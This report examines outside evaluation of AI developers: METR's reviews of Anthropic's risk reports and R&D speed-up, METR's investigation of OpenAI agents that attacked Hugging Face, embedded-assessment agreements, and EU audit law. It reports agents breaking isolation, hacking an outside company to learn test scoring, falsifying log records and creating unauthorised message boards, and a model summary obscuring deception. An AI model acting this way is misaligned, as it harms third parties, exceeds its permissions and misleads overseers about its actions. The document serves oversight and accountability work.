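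Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative. Suppose, for example, that a company asks ten of its researchers whether a model could do a junior colleague's job. Nine say no and one leaves the question blank, but the company reports that none of the ten said yes. The blank may have come from the one person who thought the model could do the job, or who wasn't sure.

The small sample would add more statistical error in this example than the miscounted answer. Even if all ten said no, as many as 26 percent of the company's researchers might think otherwise, because ten people picked at random from such a staff would all say no about 5 percent of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). With nine answers, the figure rises only to about 28 percent. But the miscount favours the company, and outsiders can't find it without the original responses.

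A more important criticism was that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before it could do all of the work. A company could truthfully report that no model can replace a researcher even if its models had doubled the speed at which every researcher works.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. In its updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still finds that Anthropic did not adequately support the conclusion.

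### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026, was 186 pages long and covered February to July, according to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk from automated R&D as low but was less sure than before, partly because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests, which could no longer measure improvement. The company also disclosed that it had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in a filter related to chemical and biological weapons. An outsider might never have found this gap, so the report was more than public relations.

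Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was now writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products. In its public report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

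METR's figure of 1.97 doesn't contradict the public statement, since it is less than 2 and came from a single indicator, while the statement was about research as a whole. But someone who reads "not yet by a factor of 2" will probably imagine a speed-up of perhaps 1.5, with some time left before it reaches 2, while someone who reads "1.97, and possibly more" will think it has more or less reached 2. The figure is also too uncertain to show that the speed-up is below 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

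The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

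Outsiders already had some reason to suspect a large speed-up. Anthropic had said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In a July note, METR (2026) used standard economic models to estimate what this implied for a researcher's total output. In one of them, the Cobb-Douglas model, a researcher's output depends on the amount of code and the amount of other work, weighted by the share of time each normally takes. If coding took half of a researcher's time and the other work stayed the same, eight times as much code would multiply total output by

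8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

All the models METR tried gave a figure above 2, assuming each line of code was as good and as concise as before. But a company whose researchers get twice as much done doesn't necessarily improve its models twice as fast, because researchers may still have to wait for computing power and their extra experiments may be less useful. The public figure on code was therefore a reason to ask how much model development had sped up, but getting closer to an answer required private evidence.

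### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day as its review of the August report. Its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

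Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, including test scores for unreleased models and the dates on which those models became available to most staff. Outsiders usually date progress by public releases, so they can miss an unreleased model that staff are already using to help build the next one. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, Brinsa writes, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

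Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. If that score was rising by 10 points per year before October 2025, METR's main estimate implies that it has since been rising by about 19 points per year.

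The table compares the main figures on Anthropic's speed-up, which measure different things.

| What the figure measures | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Code merged per day, compared with 2021–2024 | 8 times |
| How much faster staff felt they worked, in informal polls in October 2026 | About 12 times |
| Speed-up implied by one indicator in the private August report | 1.97 times |
| Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
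| The same growth under other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same growth when the analysis includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment of the rate of improvement | About 2 times |

The polls were emoji votes on Slack, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. In a separate survey of AI users, METR (2026) distinguished between how much faster people finish tasks and how much more value their work produces. People may feel much faster because they use AI for many extra jobs that weren't worth doing before, even though those jobs add little value.

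The figure of 1.4 is harder to dismiss. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would make Anthropic's progress look slower by comparison. The public can't easily judge between these explanations, and METR's overall estimate also depended on evidence it could not publish.

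METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it, but Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. One researcher told METR that people now tried many ideas they used to skip because each took a day or two to implement. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

These findings don't by themselves refute Anthropic's August statement. In August, Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what it would have been without AI, while METR's November estimate compares Anthropic's rate of progress with its earlier rate. Suppose the rate rose from 1 to 2, AI caused 80 percent of the increase, and AI gave no help in the earlier period. Without AI the rate would have been 1.2, so AI would have multiplied it by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. Anthropic's own statements in the private version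 of its report are better evidence that it understated the speed-up.

### The missing evidence

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state that it had relied on this evidence, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to METR, Anthropic said it removed these confidential details because they could help other AI developers speed up.

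This reason is plausible, because a developer that learned how Anthropic had sped up its research might copy the method, and people who worry about fast AI progress should not want that. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping the method from its rivals, so the public can't tell how many of the redactions it would have made for safety alone.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said they protected commercially sensitive details that could show other labs how to go faster. Brinsa notes that METR recorded Anthropic's reasons without endorsing them, and that METR said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". A year earlier, METR had judged the redactions to the pilot report reasonable.

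### The statement of 10 November

Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies whether the company observes a sufficient speed-up or only expects one. Anthropic said it had based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

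METR may have influenced this decision. It had just said publicly that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July, and its staff had spent weeks discussing the same data with Anthropic's researchers. But Anthropic had the data before METR did, and had already recognised in its private August report that the speed-up might exceed two. A company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to tell investors about important risks. No public document shows how Anthropic reached its decision or when it began to consider it.

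Anthropic also did not concede METR's point about July. It relied on expectations, so it could accept that the threshold now applied without saying that its earlier models had reached it.

### The October terms

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside every frontier developer and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. By 15 October, Anthropic had also signed a White House accord on outside evaluation. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which the company published that day, announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access".

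The team has six members. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report by Dmytro Syzov, describes the terms of their access. METR's staff get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague. METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, which Anthropic can't veto.

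Anthropic can still require redactions, but only in narrow categories set out in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about the design of its models. METR may tell the public what it thinks of the redactions as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

These terms restrict redactions more than those for the November assessment, for which METR reports that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR had begun that work two months before the announcement, which may explain the difference. It is not clear whether the new terms would have prevented the November redactions, because the contract's definitions may or may not treat details of how a company speeds up its research as information about the design of its models. The next few METR reports should show whether the categories are as narrow as Anthropic says.

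Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for the work directly, although Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company would prefer pooled or government funding, neither of which exists yet. A month later, Anthropic wrote that an evaluator should not depend financially or operationally on the company it evaluates. Accenture is very large and may not depend on Anthropic in that sense, but it is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and has more commercial reasons to please Anthropic than METR does.

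Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic therefore wrote most of the rules for its own evaluation, or at least had to agree to them.

### Is METR independent enough?

The harshest criticism came from Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published a month before the October terms. Gyges answers no, citing METR's social ties, finances, size and lack of authority.

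METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. METR takes no cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges regards as a form of payment because this is what the developers sell. METR also has indirect links to Anthropic through donors. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, once funded the organisation from which METR split off. METR later received $10 million through a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges admits to having no proof that this money was intended for METR when Coefficient Giving gave it to RAND.

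METR's published work is the best reply to the charge that it is too friendly with Anthropic. In May it said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. In November, a few weeks before Anthropic hoped to sell shares, it said that the August report had understated the acceleration. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic probably wouldn't have published either finding. Gyges also praises METR's professionalism and candour. But readers see only the criticisms METR chose to publish, and they can't know whether it would have been harsher on a company where its staff had no friends.

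METR's finances look less worrying than its social ties. METR's *Updates* lists about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months in 2026, so METR could probably survive without free access to any one company's models. But its work would be much harder without access to the companies themselves.

Gyges points out that METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. Two and a half full-time people were enough to study one question for eleven weeks, and six can do more. A small team can also find faults. In March 2026, METR reported that one staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. But six people can't watch everything a company of that size does, and METR evaluates other developers too. The team will have to choose a few questions and rely on Anthropic's staff to point out problems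 elsewhere.

Gyges's objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Bank supervisors work for the state and a bank can't ask them to leave, whereas Anthropic invited METR and can end the arrangement. Doing so would bring bad publicity, since Anthropic has committed itself in public and METR would be free to say what had happened. The prospect of bad publicity makes a sudden expulsion unlikely, but it gives less protection against a company that becomes slower to answer requests or declines to renew a contract. The October terms include a valuable protection of METR's right to publish what it finds, but they don't oblige Anthropic to act on it.

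Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to independence and access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also raises questions about the state of the science and the field's independence.

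Evaluators also have to protect developers' confidential information. In 2026, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but the incidents give developers a legitimate reason to be careful about what they share.

### What the reviews changed

METR's clearest effect was on the documents. Anthropic corrected its pilot report before publishing it and added some of the details METR had asked for. It also prepared revised versions of the two reports METR reviewed in the spring. The August report shows the limits of correction after publication. Investors, journalists and officials read "not yet by a factor of 2" in the middle of August, and almost twelve weeks passed before METR told them that this was an understatement. The assessment of the models themselves dated from 15 July,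 and by then METR had already tested a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, in September before its release.

There is less evidence that the reviews changed what Anthropic did. No public document shows that the company delayed a model or added a safeguard because of a review, though it may have done so privately. The reviews also had no formal role in its decisions. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's board, could request an outside review of the August report but had not. He thought it should at least request one next time. METR reviewed parts of the report anyway, but it answered to its readers, not to a body that could overrule the company's managers.

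METR confirmed Anthropic's conclusion on the most important question, whether the models posed a serious risk of catastrophe. This has some value because METR had seen private evidence and was willing to disagree on other points. But in March and May it relied partly on the fact that nothing terrible had happened since the model's release. This reasoning will be less useful for models that Anthropic uses internally long before releasing them.

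The public still has to trust that Anthropic gave METR complete and accurate data, since METR could examine only the records it knew to ask for and the company agreed to provide. The public also has to trust METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator could help check METR's conclusions by analysing the same private data without seeing them, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings. Anthropic could also agree to publish redacted evidence after a year or two, when it would be less useful to rivals, so that outsiders could check METR's judgement of it.

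## The investigation at OpenAI and the terms of its embedded assessments

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Goyal and colleagues note that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting, but OpenAI invited METR to investigate. METR and OpenAI published separate reports on 26 August. Over the next three months, OpenAI promised outside evaluators much deeper access, dismissed the employee who had been METR's technical contact, and signed agreements with four organisations.

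### Six days at OpenAI's offices

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. They read transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves.

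They also couldn't query the main model involved, an internal research prototype. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody outside OpenAI could test how the model would have behaved in other circumstances.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour. METR had described close equivalents of the first six in an earlier post, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. That question was fair, and the test did largely contribute, because many of its tasks were impossible, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. But this finding shifts some of the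 blame from OpenAI to the test. The agreement left out the questions most likely to embarrass the company, such as how well its safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether its planned fixes were adequate.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed METR to publish only thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR's November assessment of Anthropic contained no such assurance.

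METR also disclosed that its staff knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers can't know what it would have written without this worry. One reader of the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI's restrictive terms and asked for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. Investigators with a legal right of entry wouldn't depend on developers' invitations, so they wouldn't have this worry.

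### Checking that the records were complete

The investigators planned to spend only two days on site. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited the team back twice. On the last visit, OpenAI supplied a larger, overlapping set that brought the total to about 1,300. METR revised its report significantly after each return visit, so the public would have received a much poorer account if the investigation had ended on schedule.

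METR then tested whether the larger set was complete. It picked 100 messages at random from a separate record of messages between agents and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. If OpenAI had left out the agents behind a tenth of the messages, about ten of the 100 would have had no matching transcript. METR concluded that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages.

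Both records came from OpenAI, so this check doesn't rule out deception. But to hide something, the company would have had to alter both in matching ways, which is harder than leaving out a few files. Other auditors could use the same check wherever a company keeps two records of the same events.

### What the investigation cost

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long, far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to do most of the reading. METR estimates that this used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is about $22,000 per investigator per day on site, excluding salaries.

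A fuller inquiry could cost far more. The $400,000 works out at about $300 per transcript, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the same experiments. Analysing 20,000 transcripts at that price would cost about $6 million. This estimate is rough, since some of the $400,000 paid for repeated analyses and a larger inquiry could study a sample. It also leaves out the cost of examining OpenAI's safeguards and training, which METR's agreement did not cover. Even so, few non-profits could easily pay that much, and an investigator who depends on free credits can only do as much analysis as the company under investigation is willing to fund.

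Using GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis was also a problem because it was one of the models under investigation and accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying in its analysis but wasn't confident that it would have noticed a lie. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case its summary failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. Using another developer's model for part of the analysis would have reduced this risk, though OpenAI might have refused to let such sensitive records leave its systems.

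### What the outsiders added

OpenAI's technical report reconstructs what the agents did, discusses why its safeguards failed and describes how OpenAI hopes to prevent a repeat. OpenAI also engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR did not see the report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the agreed scope. The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI and the advisers it engaged for information about the safeguards and fixes.

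METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people had previously thought that only one or two agents were responsible. METR also found that agents recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

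Readers can partly judge this interpretation themselves because METR quotes the agents' reasoning. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, criticizes OpenAI's report for quoting essentially no reasoning from either the models or the staff.

METR's most worrying finding for auditors is that about 7 percent of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests. But auditors of AI agents usually rely on such logs, and they might be unable to detect a more skilful falsification from the transcript alone.

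The two reports are not fully independent, because OpenAI used METR's work in its own analysis. Any agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

### September's promises and the White House accord

On 12 September, after Anthropic had pledged to admit embedded evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI published its principles for outside assessments. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wants assessors to examine its safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. It consists of specific claims that can be tested against evidence, which gives auditors something definite to check. The principles also give developers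 time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

On 29 September, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term that President Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

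1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

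In the fourth layer, the auditor reports to a committee that can order changes, whereas METR had no such body to report to in its reviews of Anthropic. But the committee is part of the company. Mascellino's description of the layers also doesn't specify who chooses the auditor, how much the auditor may see or whether the public can read the findings.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start" and that the accord refers vaguely to possible future laws. A company that ignored the third layer would face bad publicity but no fine.

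### The dismissed researchers

By 1 October, OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager.

OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes a later statement that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident. OpenAI also denied dismissing the three for warning about the dangers of AI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers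 say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026).

Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and never acted on her request to remove it. In a joint letter on 8 October, the three denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and denied leaking to the press concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access.

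Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and Korbak's account of the reason depends on a conversation. Both sides could be partly right, since an employee whose job is to talk to auditors can still tell them something that company rules forbid. The researchers most feared that OpenAI would end its work with METR, but it has not done so.

Even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, they may discourage other staff from talking to auditors. Employees who know only that METR's main contact lost his job may volunteer less information. Clear written rules on what staff may tell an auditor would reduce this risk, and OpenAI's later agreements include some.

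### The November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses the internal workings of models. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and on OpenAI's descriptions, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

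| Assessor | What it will assess | Access | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, including unreleased ones and earlier versions from training; training data, test results and monitoring systems; some staff | The public, in two reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; probably also its monitoring | Versions of the model from that run, with its transcripts and monitoring records | OpenAI and the public |
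| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models with their written reasoning; selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents | The board's safety committee in full, the public in part |
| Goodfire | What models' internals reveal about problems in training | Model internals | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

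(Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results.)

Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. Its main purpose is to help OpenAI find and fix problems during training, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. This may well make models safer, but it doesn't give the public an independent verdict on OpenAI's claims. METR has more freedom because it can set its own priorities within the training run it is assessing.

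Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. If they all work full time, they will spend a combined total of about 500 working days there, compared with at most 18 on site for the Hugging Face investigation. Transluce gets six weeks, starting in early December, and plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the contract terms. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If they disagree, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise concerns with the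 committee directly. The committee, which has power over the company, will receive the full, unredacted findings.

The public will see much less. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction is serious because the main model in the Hugging Face attack was one of these models. If Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model, it could tell the committee but not the public or Hugging Face.

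### How a report can state its own gaps

Apollo's agreement gives it what it calls "meta-transparency" rights, which allow it to explain publicly what conditions it worked under and how they limited its findings. Its reports will list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request them merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

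The rules on conversations with staff are stricter. Apollo can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

Suppose Apollo is assessing OpenAI's claim that its models have not tried to undermine their safeguards during internal use. It finds no attempts in the monitoring records. Then an engineer mentions that one monitor was switched off for two weeks. Apollo looks for a log that would prove this but can't find one, and OpenAI declines to confirm it. Apollo can't report what the engineer said. But it could write something like this:

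> We found no attempts in the records we examined. OpenAI declined to confirm information relevant to whether those records were complete. We therefore can't conclude that no attempts took place.

On its own, the first sentence would be true but misleading. From the other two, readers can learn how far to trust it without learning the secret. They also make refusing riskier for OpenAI, because customers, journalists and regulators can ask what it would not confirm.

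With this method, readers learn that there is a gap but not how serious it is, and a two-week failure would look much the same as a two-hour one. A company could also decline so often that the report was mostly a list of gaps. Apollo can only describe gaps it knows about. If the engineer had never mentioned the monitor, the report would have contained only the first sentence, and Apollo would have had no reason to doubt it.

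### Less than employee-like access

Whether Apollo hears about such things depends on which employees it can talk to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves a list of these employees in advance. If anyone else contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about the company therefore can't easily raise it with Apollo in confidence, which matters more after the October dismissals.

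Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem really able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to retract quietly.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

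The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Transluce says that its access "is not comparable" to that of an employee. The terms also fall short of those Anthropic has announced for METR. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack the access or resources they need. Seven weeks later Apollo accepted narrower terms, though it calls the arrangement a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations.

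It is less clear how much the missing access will matter. An assessor with a specific question, such as whether a training run rewarded deception, may need the right data more than access to Slack. Broad access is more useful for finding problems that nobody thought to include in the contract. In August, several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, weeks before the period under investigation. OpenAI had also mentioned this in a public talk, but an evaluator can't count on a company to announce every such problem.

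Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements as valuable work that OpenAI allowed voluntarily, but insists that they don't fulfil Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI instead presents them as fulfilling the White House accord, a claim he finds plausible. The claim is probably right, but the accord asks only for an independent assessment of whether a company's controls work, which is much easier to provide than employee-like access.

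## What European and American law requires of platforms and model developers

METR and the other evaluators could work inside Anthropic and OpenAI only because the companies let them in, and the White House accord that encourages such access is voluntary. By law, the European Union already requires the largest online platforms to pay for a yearly audit, and Illinois will require the largest AI developers to have one from 2028. California and New York require developers only to describe how they use outside assessors. The European Commission can also conduct its own inspections of the most widely used kind of AI model.

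### The yearly audit of large platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the act, such as explaining how its algorithms choose what to recommend, handling reports of illegal content, and assessing the risks its service poses to society. The auditor also checks whether the company has kept any promises it made under the act's voluntary codes of conduct.

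These auditors have much stronger rights than METR had at OpenAI. The platform must give them all relevant data, let them onto its premises and answer their questions, and it must not try to influence the result. An audit firm can't take the job if it sold the platform other services on the audited matters in the past year, and it can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Its fee can't depend on the result. But the platform still chooses and pays the firm, so the firm has much the same reason to please its client as auditors had in Gujarat.

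For each duty, the auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The auditor then gives an overall opinion on the same scale, which is negative if any conclusion is negative. A platform that breaks one duty out of 40 therefore gets the same overall opinion as one that breaks 30, and readers have to check the separate conclusions to tell them apart.

Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend specific changes, and the platform must state in writing within one month how it will respond. It can reject a recommendation, but it must explain why and describe what it will do instead. New York City's audit law for hiring tools does not require such a response.

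The platform must send the audit and its response to the regulators, and publish both within three months of receiving the audit, though it can remove confidential information from the public version. This process is slow. The first platforms had to comply from late August 2023 and had until late November 2024 to publish their first audits, so the public might have waited 14 months to read about a breach from September 2023.

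### The Commission's case against X

The European Commission can also investigate a platform without waiting for its auditor. Both the Commission and the auditor can check, for example, whether a large platform keeps a searchable public archive of the advertisements it shows, as Article 39 requires. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023. In July 2024, a month before X's first audit was due, it told X of its preliminary view that the company's archive broke the rules.

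In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, one of which concerned its advertising archive. The Commission found that the archive left out important information, such as each advertisement's content and who paid for it, and that long delays and other barriers made it hard to use. Anyone using the archive could notice faults like these, which may be why the Commission didn't need an auditor to find them.

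An auditor who found the same faults could have reported a negative conclusion and recommended fixes, and X would have had to respond within a month. The auditor could not have fined X or ordered it to fix anything. However, the Commission took 17 months to get from its preliminary view to a fine, and X was due for two audits in that time. An auditor's conclusion doesn't bind the Commission, so the Commission can later fine a platform for breaching a duty even if the auditor found that it complied.

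### Self-assessment under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 relies much less on outside auditors. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including screening job applicants, marking exams and deciding who gets credit. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the act's requirements, including those for data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight.

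Most providers of high-risk systems can do this check themselves. They review their own technical documents and quality controls, sign a declaration that the system conforms, and add the CE mark. The main exceptions are AI in products that already need outside approval and some biometric systems, such as face recognition, whose makers have not fully followed official European standards. A "notified body", an organisation that a national authority has approved for the work, assesses these systems.

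In Europe, a model like Epic's for predicting sepsis would probably need an outside assessment, because it would count as a medical device. A program that ranks job applicants would not need one there, but New York City requires an independent bias audit of such programs.

Self-assessment is defensible because the act covers a very large number of systems, there are few qualified assessors, and national authorities can later demand a provider's documents and penalise it if the system doesn't conform. But the threat of penalties works only if the authorities check, and an agency that waits for complaints may find little, as happened in New York City.

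Providers don't have to do even this yet. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Outside evaluation of general-purpose models

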